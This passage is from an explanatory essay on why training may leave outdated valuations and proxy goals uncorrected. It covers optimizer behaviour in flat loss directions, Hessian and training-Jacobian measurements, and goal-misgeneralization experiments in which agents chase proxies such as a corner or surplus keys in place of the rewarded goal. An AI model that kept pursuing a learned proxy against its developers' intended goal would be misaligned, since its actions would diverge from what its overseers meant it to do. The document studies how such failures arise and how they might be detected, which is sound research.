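Adam has been the default optimizer for large language models over the past decade, according to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Muon Outperforms Adam*. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares. After a correction for the first few steps, when the averages are still filling up, it changes the weight by

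$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

If a weight's gradient is steady, $m$ equals the gradient and $\sqrt v$ equals its absolute value, so Adam moves the weight by about $\eta$ per step however small the gradient is. At a learning rate of 0.001, it would remove an error of 0.1 in about a hundred steps, and low curvature would hardly slow the correction.

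With noise, $\sqrt v$ is roughly the noise level $s$, while the average of $m$ is still the corrective gradient $\lambda d$. An average step then removes a share $\eta\lambda/s$ of the deviation, and the half-life is about

$$\frac{0.693\,s}{\eta\lambda}.$$

For a curvature of 0.01 and noise of 0.1, this is about 6,900 steps. The size of the gradient matters only relative to its noise. Liu and colleagues calculate the long-run spread for a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each noisy gradient, and their formula gives about 0.08 here.

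Adam therefore cancels the effect of low stakes when the same rewards produce both the signal and the noise, because dividing all the rewards by ten leaves its updates unchanged. It cancels only part of the effect of rarity. In the key collector whose noise comes only from surplus keys, making surplus keys a hundred times rarer divides the signal by a hundred but the noise by only ten. The half-life then rises a hundredfold under gradient descent but only tenfold under Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, from about 210 steps to about 2,100.

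When surplus keys are rarer still, Adam can preserve the stale value. With a common setting, Adam averages the squared gradients over roughly a thousand steps. If a surplus key turns up only once in ten thousand steps, this average, $v$, fades almost to zero between encounters, so Adam rescales each new gradient by its own size and only the direction matters. Nine encounters in ten push the valuation up towards 1, and the tenth pushes it down by no more than each of the others pushes it up. The valuation therefore settles near 1, the most common outcome, instead of at the average of 0.9, and an agent that began with the stale value of 1 would keep it.

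Weight decay becomes relatively strong under Adam because many implementations don't divide it by the noise. With curvature $\lambda = 0.01$ and noise $s = 0.1$, the correction pulls the valuation towards its right value with strength $\lambda/s = 0.1$. A weight decay of 0.1 pulls it towards zero with the same strength, so a surplus key worth 0.9 ends up valued at about 0.45.

### Errors spread over several weights

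Adam scales the step for each weight separately, but a flat direction usually combines many weights. In the mouse example, the fast direction changed the sum of the values of cheese and corner, and the slow one shifted value between them. Each weight alone has a curvature of 1, so rescaling the weights by their own curvatures would not bring the speeds of the two directions closer together.

Noise creates the same difficulty for Adam. When the cheese is in the corner, a surprising reward pushes both weights the same way. These pushes determine $\sqrt v$ for both weights, and Adam divides the faint signal about the corner by the same large number. With noise of 0.3 and the cheese elsewhere in one maze in a hundred, moving the misplaced value back has a half-life of about 21,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. If the network stored the sum and the difference as separate weights, it would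 be about 2,100. (This resembles Adam's failure on the inputs with little reward variation that Razin and colleagues studied.)

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that this limit matters. In the attention matrices of a language model with 124 million parameters, they estimated curvatures from about $10^{-2}$ down to $10^{-8}$, with the largest about 2.6 million times the smallest positive one. They then built quadratic problems with similar properties. On these problems, Adam reduced the loss about as much as plain gradient descent did, and the curvature along its steps was also similar.

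### Muon evens out a whole matrix

Muon, a newer optimizer, works on a weight matrix as a whole. It adds up recent gradients into a matrix $B$, counting older ones less. A singular value decomposition, $B = U\Sigma V^\top$, splits $B$ into patterns, each linking one combination of the layer's inputs to one combination of its outputs. The singular values in $\Sigma$ are the strengths of these patterns. Muon sets the nonzero ones to 1 and changes the weights by $-\eta\,UV^\top$. In practice it approximates $UV^\top$ with a few matrix multiplications instead of computing the decomposition.

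Muon thus takes as large a step along a faint pattern in the gradient as along the strongest one, even if the faint pattern involves every weight in the matrix. If correcting the value of surplus keys is such a pattern, Muon could correct it much faster than Adam. But if the faint pattern is mostly noise, Muon enlarges the noise too. Averaging over recent gradients helps only a little. With a typical averaging factor of 0.95, it cuts independent noise to about a sixth, which raises the key collector's signal from 1% of the noise to about 6%.

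Wang and colleagues compared Muon and Adam on the 124-million-parameter model, at points where both had reached the same validation loss. They split each step's effect on the loss into the decrease expected from the slope and the increase due to curvature. The expected decreases were similar. Muon's steps were about as long as Adam's, but the increase due to curvature was smaller because the curvature along Adam's steps was on average 1.76 times as high.

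The difference between Adam and Muon grew when the data were unbalanced. Wang and colleagues trained models with 9 million parameters on artificial text and varied how uneven its word frequencies were. With Muon's curvature on the most even text set to 1, the curvature along Adam's steps rose from 1.63 to 2.38 as the text became more uneven, while the curvature along Muon's rose only to 1.25. So where some things are rare, as surplus keys are, Muon's steps lie less along steep directions than Adam's do. The study did not track whether particular errors in flat directions shrank faster with Muon.

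They also prove that Muon can reach a lower loss than gradient descent on a quadratic with one group of steep directions and one group of flat ones. If a tenth of the directions are steep, it is enough that the curvature in the steep directions is more than 9 times that in the flat ones, and that the gradient in each steep direction is less than 9 times that in each flat one. Both conditions can hold only if the errors are larger in the flat directions than in the steep ones. This is plausible late in training, when the errors in the steep directions have mostly gone and a stale valuation would still remain.

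### Momentum allows a higher learning rate

Momentum, which Adam and Muon both include, replaces the latest gradient with a running average of recent ones. This average cannot exceed the largest gradient in it, and on a gentle, steady slope it equals the slope. Momentum therefore does not gather speed along the valley floor like a heavy ball, although it is usually pictured that way.

*Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (Lu, Bian et al., 2026) proves that momentum hardly changes the speed along a very flat, slowly turning valley floor if the learning rate stays the same. Momentum helps indirectly, by damping the oscillations across the valley. This raises the highest stable learning rate by a factor of about $(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the share of the running average carried over at each step. For $\beta = 0.9$ the factor is 19. In a direction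 a million times flatter than the steepest, the half-life of an error then falls from about 347,000 steps at the stability limit without momentum to about 18,000 at the limit with it.

Their experiments with a 20-million-parameter language model agree. At a learning rate of 1, stochastic gradient descent diverged without momentum but trained well with $\beta = 0.9$ or 0.95. At a learning rate of 0.1, changing $\beta$ from 0.9 to 0.95 made almost no difference. Under Adam, too, more momentum allowed higher learning rates, until $\beta$ came close to 1. (Some software leaves out the factor $1-\beta$ when it adds the new gradient. Turning up momentum there also turns up the effective learning rate, so momentum itself seems to speed up training.)

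The higher learning rate also adds noise. If $s$ stays the same, multiplying the learning rate by 19 makes the long-run spread in a flat direction about 4.4 times as large. In steep directions, noise can outweigh progress. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) proves for noisy quadratics that, at some learning rates, the flat part of an update lowers the expected loss while the steep part raises it.

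### How much of the half-life survives

When noise dominates the gradient, errors still shrink roughly exponentially under Adam, but their half-life depends on curvature divided by the noise's standard deviation, rather than on curvature alone. In a direction a million times flatter than the steepest, gradient descent corrects errors a million times more slowly. Adam corrects them only a thousand times more slowly if the direction belongs to a single weight and the noise variance is proportional to curvature. If the variance is instead proportional to curvature to the power 1.4, as Zhang and colleagues measured for some classifiers, Adam's correction is about 63 times slower, assuming the power law extends that far.

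An error with a half-life of 100 steps in the steep direction would then have a half-life of between 6,300 and 100,000 steps in the flat direction, instead of 100 million. Many training runs are long enough to remove much of the error. The earlier tables therefore overstate the longest half-lives for Adam when a valuation has its own weight.

When a valuation is spread over weights that also contribute to steep directions, the noise from those directions hides its signal. Large networks probably store most valuations this way, because each weight usually takes part in many computations. Muon may do better if a valuation forms a distinct pattern within one weight matrix, but it still needs a signal that stands out from the noise. Where the curvature is exactly zero, no optimizer has a signal to enlarge, and only noise, weight decay or side effects of other learning can move the valuation.

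## What training leaves unchanged in real networks

How long a stale valuation lasts depends on how flat its direction is compared with the steepest direction in the network. Researchers have measured the curvature of trained networks since the 1990s, and one experiment tracked small changes in the weights through an entire training run. None of these studies were about valuations, but they show how many directions training leaves almost unchanged in a real network.

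### Many flat directions and a few steep ones

The first measurements, which Arjevani dates to 1998, used networks small enough for researchers to compute the whole Hessian. Most of its eigenvalues lie close to zero, and a few are much larger. Gur-Ari and colleagues credit two papers from 2016 and 2017 with analysing this pattern in depth. In a classifier, the number of large eigenvalues roughly equals the number of classes, so a network that recognizes the ten digits has about ten steep directions, however many parameters it has.

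Arjevani proves that, as the layers of one type of network get wider, almost all eigenvalues are near zero even before training, at the random starting weights. Some trained networks also have groups of eigenvalues that are close to zero but still positive, so training would correct errors in those directions given enough steps.

One can multiply a large language model's Hessian by a vector without writing the Hessian down, by computing the gradient at two nearby points along that vector and taking the difference. The Lanczos method starts from a random vector, repeats this multiplication several times and condenses the results into a short list of curvature values. Each value's weight estimates the share of directions with roughly that curvature.

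*HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) applied the method to a 70-billion-parameter language model, a version of Llama trained on outputs from DeepSeek. It used ten multiplications, so ten values represent 70 billion eigenvalues. One value near zero has practically all the weight. The other nine together have less than a billionth of the weight, which corresponds to a few dozen directions. The last row of the table gives the results as half-lives for plain gradient descent, with a learning rate of 1 divided by the largest positive curvature.

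| | Encyclopedia text | News text |
|---|---|---|
| Value with nearly all the weight | 0.0145 | 0.0000011 |
| Largest positive value | 21,408 | 23,686 |
| Most negative value | −82,222 | −72,160 |
| Half-life at the first value, in steps | about 1 million | about 15 billion |

The two estimates of a typical half-life differ by a factor of more than 10,000. Granziol thinks that another random starting vector could move the central value by as much, and he concludes that the method cannot be used to determine whether the Hessian has many exactly flat directions or only nearly flat ones. He adds that the distinction hardly matters for practical purposes such as compressing a model. A stale valuation would survive most training runs with either half-life.

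In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) extended the method to OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters. They again used only ten multiplications, on passages of 64 tokens. They also skipped re-orthogonalization, a step that stops rounding errors from producing false copies of eigenvalues, because storing the vectors it requires would have taken too much memory. They call the result "only indicative", partly because OpenAI has not published what the model trained on.

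Both large models have large negative eigenvalues, so neither is at a minimum of the measured loss. This is probably because the researchers measured the loss on text the models weren't trained on. Granziol checked this with Pythia-12B, whose training data is public. Its negative eigenvalues disappeared when he measured the loss on enough of that data, but large ones remained on other text, no matter how much he used.

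These spectra therefore describe a somewhat different landscape from the one that shaped the model. They also measure the curvature of the text-prediction loss, whereas correcting an agent's stale valuation depends on the curvature of its reward, and a direction that is flat for one could be steep for the other.

Granziol and Juarev tested whether the curvature within each layer is enough to predict how the Hessian acts on a random vector. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, ignoring the interactions between layers gave an average error of 94%. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write code, the error was 121%, and the predicted direction was almost unrelated to the true one. Muon, which evens out one weight matrix at a time, may therefore miss a flat direction that runs through many layers, as a valuation might.

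### Following a change through training

A Hessian describes the loss at one moment in training, so using it to predict how much of an error survives requires assuming that the curvature stays roughly the same for the rest of the run. Belrose and Scherlis avoided this assumption by measuring survival directly.

Suppose we change a network's starting weights very slightly in some direction and train it again on the same data in the same order. Training has carried the change through if the final weights differ by as much as the starting weights did, and erased it if they don't differ at all. Belrose and Scherlis computed this for all directions at once by differentiating the final weights with respect to the starting weights, which gives a matrix called the training Jacobian. Its singular values are the factors by which training shrinks or magnifies a small change along each of a set of perpendicular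 directions.

In a quadratic valley, that factor is the surviving share from the decay formula. In a real network, the measured factor also includes everything the formula leaves out, such as curvature that changes during training.

The main network had one hidden layer and 4,810 parameters, and it trained on small images of handwritten digits until its training loss was close to zero. About 3,000 of the 4,810 singular values were extremely close to one. A change along any of these directions also came out pointing almost exactly the way it went in. Training magnified changes along about 500 other directions, some of them by orders of magnitude, and shrank them along about 750. (The borders between the three groups are gradual.)

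Belrose and Scherlis call the 3,000 directions the bulk. They moved the trained weights along individual directions and measured how much the network's predictions changed. On test images similar to the training images, moving along bulk directions had virtually no effect. On images of random noise, it changed the predictions about as much as moving along other directions did. It also changed the predictions much more on digits with inverted colours than on ordinary digits.

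This is the closest direct test of step 5 of the argument, the claim that some stale valuations survive training. Nearly all of the initial deviation remained at the end, despite ample opportunity for training to remove it. Like a stale valuation, it had no effect in the situations that training covered but had one elsewhere.

The most obvious limitation is that the experiment changed the weights of an image classifier, which has no goals, rather than an agent's valuations. A different guess about an image of random noise is also very different from a habit of fetching keys, and the experiment doesn't show whether the surviving changes produce any organized behaviour.

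A second gap is that Belrose and Scherlis added their changes to random starting weights, whereas an agent has to learn a valuation before it can become stale. They increased the change along one typical bulk direction, and training still preserved it at a size of 1,000. A nearly flat direction would be unlikely to stay flat over that distance, so the network's output on the training images probably didn't depend on this direction at all. A weight attached to a pixel that is blank in every training image would behave this way, but training could never have taught the network anything through such a weight either.

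To imitate a learned valuation that has become outdated, one could train a network on one dataset, switch to another, and compute the training Jacobian for the second phase alone.

Belrose and Scherlis found that the bulk covered much the same directions when they shuffled the labels randomly or used a different random start, but nearly disappeared when they replaced the images with noise. Which directions survive seems to depend mostly on which situations occur in training and much less on which answers are correct. If this carries over to agents, rewarding different behaviour in the same mazes would leave most flat directions flat, and adding new kinds of maze would do more to expose old valuations to correction.

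The result may not depend on this network's size or optimizer (stochastic gradient descent with momentum). In an appendix, Belrose and Scherlis repeated the calculation for a network with 61,706 parameters, trained with Adam on a larger set of digits. Most singular values were again very close to one. Computing these values took hundreds of days of processor time, and the researchers did not have time to find the corresponding directions, so they could not test what those directions do. The larger network is still about a million times smaller than the language models whose spectra appear above.

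### Small changes that grow

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) report a result in *The Butterfly Effect* that seems to contradict all this. They copied a network, changed one copy slightly and trained both on the same data in the same order. They then measured the loss along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. If the loss rises in between, a barrier separates the two networks, and they have ended up in different valleys.

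Changing one copy of a standard image classifier by 0.01% of the size of its initial weights, at the start of training, was enough to produce a large barrier between the two copies. Changing even a single weight was enough. Reordering the units of one copy to match the other did not lower the barriers, so the two copies had probably learned different functions.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of change. Belrose and Scherlis considered one direction at a time, while Kwok and colleagues mostly changed many weights at once, either at random or along the gradient for a batch of data. In the digit network, a random change would have about a tenth of its squared length in the 500 or so directions that training magnifies. That part grows until it accounts for most of the distance between the copies, even if training leaves the part in the 3,000 quiet directions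 unchanged. Training can therefore be chaotic overall and still preserve changes in most directions.

The chaos fades early in training. When Kwok and colleagues made the same changes only 0.5% of the way through training, the barriers were much lower. Halfway through, only very large changes, about 10% of the size of the initial weights, still produced a barrier. Stale valuations take time to form, so they are more likely to be a problem in this later period. But the absence of a barrier doesn't show whether training removed the change. The two copies may have converged to the same point, or they may have stayed apart in a region where the loss is flat.

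Longer pretraining made image classifiers steadily more settled. But when Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT on two question-answering and inference tasks, the version with the most pretraining, 2 million steps, had the highest barriers. They found a similar trend when they fine-tuned OLMo, a more recent language model, on school mathematics. So the effect of later training on an old valuation may depend on the task in ways that the amount of earlier training does not predict.

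### Does learning happen in the flat directions?

A more serious objection is that training makes most of its progress in flat directions, so it seems odd that errors there would survive.

The objection grew out of a disagreement about how much learning happens in the steep directions. Gur-Ari and colleagues found that after a short period of training, the gradient lies almost entirely within the few steepest directions, and the space these directions span changes only slowly. They suggested that learning might happen mostly there. *There is a Singularity in the Loss Landscape*, a 2022 study, gave early evidence against this. It split each gradient into its steep part and the rest, and found that a step along the rest consistently lowered the training loss.

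In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) discarded part of each update during training. The training loss stopped falling when they kept only the part along the steepest directions, but training went about as well as before when they removed only that part. They saw similar behaviour with large learning rates, momentum and adaptive optimizers.

Others have since repeated the experiment with the same outcome:

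- Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, switched to one part of the update at different points in a run. Steep-only training that began at step 30 made progress until about step 50 and then stalled.
- Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BSFA*, confirmed the result on a transformer with 2 million parameters. Tripling the flat part of its updates sped up training considerably, whereas tripling the whole update made training diverge.
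- Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, trained four copies of a network in parallel and averaged them every five steps. Keeping only the steep part of the averaged update stalled training, while removing that part made little difference.

The steep part is still useful. Zakarin and Singh found that without it, the curvature kept rising, and training often diverged at higher learning rates. Their best results on test images also came from updates that gave the steep part relatively more weight, even though emphasizing the flat part lowered the training loss further.

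In the river-valley picture of language-model pretraining, the loss is a valley with steep walls and a floor that slopes gently downwards. Noise and large steps throw the parameters from one wall to the other, so at almost every moment the gradient points across the valley rather than along it. These sideways movements cancel out, and the lasting progress comes from the slow drift down the floor.

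The loss often drops quickly when a warmup-stable-decay schedule lowers the learning rate at the end of a run. This happens because the parameters stop bouncing back and forth in steep directions and settle near the minimum there. The drop therefore doesn't show that training has corrected errors in flat directions.

### Two meanings of "bulk"

The findings conflict partly because the papers use the word "bulk" differently. Song and colleagues, and those who repeated their experiment, use it for every direction outside the steepest few. For the digit network, which has ten classes, that would be 4,800 of the 4,810 directions. Belrose and Scherlis use it only for the 3,000 or so directions along which changes to the initial parameters persist through training. The wider bulk also contains about 1,800 directions along which training does alter those changes, and the learning may happen along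 these.

Belrose and Scherlis tested this by restricting training to sets of directions. Training made no progress within the bulk they identified, and it worked only after they added about a thousand more directions. Training in all the directions outside that bulk worked essentially as well as ordinary training. The weights also moved little along the bulk during ordinary training.

The rest of the conflict disappears once we distinguish a slope from a small deviation. Take a valley with three parameters:

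$$L = 5y^2 - 0.01\,x + 0.000005\,z^2.$$

Here $y$ runs between the walls, with a curvature of 10. The floor slopes steadily downwards along $x$. The third parameter, $z$, is the value of a surplus key. It should be 0 but starts at 0.3, and the curvature along $z$ is 0.00001. The learning rate is 0.1, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 affects only the gradient along $y$. The table shows what happens over 10,000 steps.

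| Parameter | Typical gradient | Movement | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y$, across the valley | 1 | back and forth by about 0.1 | none on average |
| $x$, along the floor | 0.01 | 10 | −0.1 |
| $z$, the stale valuation | 0.000003 | from 0.3 to 0.297 | less than 0.00000001 |

Typically, around 99.99% of the gradient's squared length is along $y$, as Gur-Ari and colleagues would expect. The loss stops falling if we keep only that part of each update, and falls as before if we remove it. The example reproduces the projection experiments, yet 99% of the stale valuation remains at the end. Both $x$ and $z$ belong to the bulk in the wider sense, but only $x$ contributes noticeably to learning.

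The example also shows a limit of the training Jacobian. If we start $x$ a little further downstream, it ends up further downstream by the same amount, so the singular value is exactly one even though $x$ has moved a long way. A singular value of one means that training preserves *differences* between starting points, but the parameter itself may still move. This is why the separate finding that weights moved little along the bulk is important.

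A real valley floor eventually reaches a minimum. Suppose $x$ is instead 1,000 units from its minimum and has the same curvature as $z$. Its gradient is then 0.00001 times 1,000, or 0.01, as before. In 10,000 steps it moves about 10 units, or 1% of the distance to its minimum, and lowers the loss by about 0.1. The stale valuation also covers 1% of its distance in those steps.

Both parameters follow the same decay formula. A network can therefore learn a lot in flat directions because some parameters have far to move, yet leave nearly all of a small error uncorrected.

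This also limits what faster movement in flat directions can achieve. Zhou and colleagues turned their finding into a training method that shrinks the steep part of each update and enlarges the flat part. When they multiplied the flat part by four, an image classifier needed 50 passes through the data to reach the accuracy that normally took 200. For two small language models, the method roughly halved the training time compared with AdamW, a common version of Adam. Multiplying the flat part by four would also cut the half-life of the key collector's error from about 693,000 steps to about 173,000, but 96% of the error would still remain after 10,000 steps, compared with 99% without the change.

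## Experiments on proxy goals that training rarely contradicts

The curvature measurements came from networks that classify images or predict text, and none tracked what an agent pursues. To study an agent's goals, researchers train it in an environment where two goals require nearly the same actions, then test it where the goals require different actions to see which one it follows.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent remains competent in a new situation but earns little reward because it acts as if it were pursuing a proxy goal, like the mouse that still runs to the corner after the cheese has moved. A mouse that bumps into walls would not count, because it has lost its skill at mazes.

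A stale valuation can act as a proxy goal, but an agent with a proxy goal may also have pursued the wrong thing from the start.

### The first demonstrations

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and earns reward only by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers later moved it to random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomization helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, and the agents could later find it anywhere.

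Langosco and colleagues also built a version of the key collector's mazes, which Matthew Barnett had proposed in 2019. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though half were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. No training maze had more keys than chests, so this experiment concerns how a habit carries over to new mazes, not how slowly training corrects it.

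The CoinRun agents had a policy that chose actions and a critic that predicted future reward, and the two had learned different proxies. The critic predicted the most reward just in front of the end wall. When the researchers made that wall passable, the policy moved the agent through it in all 114 episodes in which the agent reached it. Someone who read only the critic's predictions could therefore miss an uncorrected proxy in the policy.

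### Varying the share of distinguishing mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how often training must contradict a proxy before the agent drops it by varying the share $\alpha$ of distinguishing mazes from 0.001% to 10%. For comparison, they also trained some agents on no distinguishing mazes and others on only distinguishing mazes. All three environments were 13-by-13 grids with walls on about a quarter of the squares. The last column of the table gives the approximate share at which ordinary training, which draws mazes at random from a fixed mix, stopped producing misgeneralization.

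| Environment | Usual training maze | Distinguishing maze | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same square | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

The researchers trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Training lasted 200 million moves, except in Keys and Chests, where it lasted 400 million. They then tested each agent on 256 distinguishing mazes.

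Keys and Chests is the closest of the three to a stale valuation, because its proxy is a means to the true goal. It uses the same rules as the key collector's mazes. An episode ends when the mouse has opened as many chests as the maze's keys and chests allow, or after 128 moves. In a distinguishing maze, seven of the ten keys are useless.

Hoarding keys takes the mouse time. The discount factor was 0.999, so a detour of ten moves reduces the value of every later chest by about 1%. If each surplus key took ten moves, collecting all seven before the first chest would reduce the value of every chest by about 7%. That is the kind of slight error the argument is about, but the loss can be much larger if the mouse reaches the limit of 128 moves and leaves chests unopened.

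The researchers checked that low scores came from hoarding keys rather than a lack of skill. The agents that did badly in the distinguishing mazes still did well in the usual ones. They carried more keys on average in the distinguishing mazes, and the number of keys rose as the reward fell.

Even a 1% share in the table is a large number of mazes. Each round of training used 256 parallel mazes, and the 200 million moves of training took about 6,100 rounds, or 1.6 million mazes. With a 1% share, the mouse in Cheese in the Corner saw the cheese in new positions in about 15,600 mazes, and it still learned to go to the corner. With the smallest share, it saw new positions in about 16 mazes.

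### From possible to likely

Such a mouse loses little in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem, which lies behind the 0.01 example at the start, also bounds how badly the mouse may do afterwards. Scale the total reward in each maze to lie between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the shortfall in average reward at which training may stop, $\beta$ the share of distinguishing mazes after training, and $C$ an amount that a policy can lose in each of them while pursuing the proxy perfectly. If

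$$\alpha \le \varepsilon,$$

then some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best training score is optimal for the proxy goal after training and falls short of the best true reward by more than $\beta C$.

The policy in the proof follows the proxy everywhere. It loses at most $\alpha$ on average in training, but after training it loses more than $C$ in each of the distinguishing mazes, which then make up a share $\beta$ of all mazes. With $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.5$, a policy that misses at most 1% of the possible reward in training may miss more than half of it later.

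A mouse that always goes to the cheese also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best score, so the theorem gives no reason to expect one mouse over the other. The experiments give a reason, but only for these networks and mazes. In CoinRun, a share of 2% was enough, and nobody tested a smaller one.

Rarity probably does not fully explain the two thresholds of 10%. The mouse's policy may also be saturated, so that a maze with the cheese elsewhere gives it the same zero reward on every attempt. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not measure how much of the delay came from saturation. In Cheese in the Corner, the error also reduces reward only slightly on average, but within a distinguishing maze the mouse can lose all of its reward.

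The way a network's input is encoded also affects robustness. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's observation marked the dish in six separate layers and the cheese in only one, which made the dish easier to learn about. With one layer for each, even ordinary training became fairly robust at small shares.

Suppose a linear model values a square by adding one weight for each layer that marks it. Six layers mark the dish and one marks the cheese, the two always coincide, and all the weights start at zero. Every weight then receives the same gradient, so when the total reaches 1, the dish weights hold 6/7 of it and the cheese weight holds 1/7. With one layer each, the split would be even. The more credit training first gives the proxy, the further it has to move the valuation when a rare example contradicts the proxy.

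### Longer training

If contradictions correct the proxy, longer training should help by providing more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this only in Cheese on a Dish, with three runs per setting, by extending ordinary training from 200 million to 1,500 million moves. When 0.1% of the mazes contradicted the proxy, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing. With smaller shares, the extra training brought diminishing returns, and the agents still did worse than most agents trained for 200 million moves on specially selected mazes.

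The result roughly fits the idea that the outcome depends on the number of contradictions, though it looks disappointing for longer training. A share of 1% over 200 million moves gives about 2 million moves in distinguishing mazes, and a share of 0.1% over 1,500 million moves gives 1.5 million. A share of 0.01% over the longer run gives only 150,000, because the run is 7.5 times longer than in the 1% case but the distinguishing mazes are a hundred times rarer.

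### Selecting mazes by regret

Showing the agent the rare mazes more often should strengthen the correction to a valuation, since the correction is proportional to $\alpha$. But developers usually don't know which proxy the agent has learned, so they can't pick out the distinguishing mazes by hand.

One way to find mazes where a proxy goal fails is to measure the agent's regret, which is the difference between the highest expected reward possible in a maze and the agent's own expected reward there. A mouse that always heads for the corner has no regret in mazes with the cheese in the corner and high regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere and within reach. As the mouse learns to find the cheese in those mazes, its regret there falls, and other mazes then have the highest regret.

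Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum loses at most $\varepsilon$ under any later mix of the same mazes. This holds if the agent can see the whole maze, because some policy then has no regret in any maze. The guarantee assumes that training finds the worst mazes and that the reward function is correct even in rare ones.

They tested two practical methods. Prioritized level replay stores 4,096 mazes, regularly tries new ones from the usual mix, and keeps the ones with the highest estimated regret to train on. ACCEL does the same but also adds slightly altered copies of stored mazes. In the main experiments, these changes could move a wall or the mouse's starting point but could not turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one.

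In most settings, both methods raised the share of distinguishing mazes well above $\alpha$. In Cheese in the Corner, agents generalized correctly with a share of 1%, and sometimes less, where ordinary training needed 10%. The best combination was ACCEL with exact regret, which worked well in all three environments even at 0.001%, where random sampling produces only a few dozen distinguishing mazes in a whole run. A separate program calculated exact regret by solving each maze, which for Keys and Chests meant comparing 21,600 orders in which to collect things. When the researchers allowed alterations that could create distinguishing mazes, ACCEL worked even with none in the original mix.

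Exact regret is rarely available because it requires knowing the best possible score. The practical estimate is the highest reward the agent has ever earned in a maze minus its recent average there. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it used this estimate. If a hoarding mouse always opens two of the three chests before time runs out, its highest and average rewards are the same, so the estimated regret is zero, although a better mouse would open the third chest. High rewards are also more likely to occur by chance in the usual mazes, where chests are plentiful, so the estimate tends to be higher there. ACCEL therefore made more copies of the wrong mazes, which magnified the bias.

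Selecting the mazes with the lowest reward does not work either. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in Cheese in the Corner, walls usually cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the stored mazes, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary mazes. Selecting for high regret avoids this problem because no policy can do better in an unsolvable maze, so the regret there is zero.

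Even a perfect estimate of regret mainly corrects for how rarely a maze appears. If a surplus key delays the mouse by only a few moves, regret in that maze is small, and mazes in which the agent makes worse mistakes will fill the store first. An outdated value that persists because it lowers reward only slightly may therefore persist even when mazes are selected by regret.

### Changing the goal after the habit has formed

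Each of these agents started from random weights and trained on the same mix of mazes throughout, so none had to give up something that had once been useful. The experiments show that training often fails to correct a proxy when contradictions are rare, but they don't isolate the effect of having valued the proxy earlier.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, changed the goal partway through training. Their agents looked for coloured shapes in small mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and a penalty of 0.1 for every other move. They trained 96 agents, one for each pair of goals, using PPO for 3 million moves with one goal object, such as a blue diamond, and then for another 3 million with a second, such as a cross in another colour. Another 12 agents trained on a single goal.

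Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 episodes per pair. They summarized the choices with Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The ratings predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate them, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences.

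The agents kept their old preferences after the second stage of training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the cross. Across all the two-stage agents, colours and shapes that appeared only in the first goal ended with much higher ratings than they did in similar agents whose first goal had lacked them. Performance often fell when the goal changed but recovered quickly, so the old preferences did not stop the agents from learning the new task.

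The explanation may be the simplest kind of flatness. In the mazes used for this comparison, the new goal was the only object present during the second stage, so the agent never had to choose between the old goal and the new one. The share of distinguishing mazes was zero. Brown and Young's model of the process leads to the same conclusion. It gives every colour and shape a value, adds these up to get an object's value $v$, and changes them by policy gradient. Each update equals

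$$(1-\tau v)\,\sigma(v)\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)$$

times a fixed direction that depends only on the features of the current goal. Here $\tau$ is the weight of a bonus for random behaviour. The factor $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ is the one that slows a saturated policy. Nothing in the update pushes specifically against the old goal.

In a version with $\tau = 1$, all features are equally easy to learn and start at zero. Training on a red diamond continues until its value reaches 1, with 0.5 each for red and diamond. If the goal then changes to a red cross, red already contributes 0.5, so red and cross gain 0.25 each. The agent ends with 0.75 for red, 0.5 for diamond and 0.25 for cross. Diamond therefore has twice the value of cross, although diamonds no longer earn any reward. The real agents showed a similar pattern. The feature shared by both goals gained value, and the new feature gained less than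 it would have on its own.

The full model predicted the preferred object in 88% of clear-cut cases. A version that ignored everything except the last goal predicted it in 77%, so earlier training clearly mattered. The order of the stages mattered much less, since a version that treated both stages as simultaneous reached 87%.

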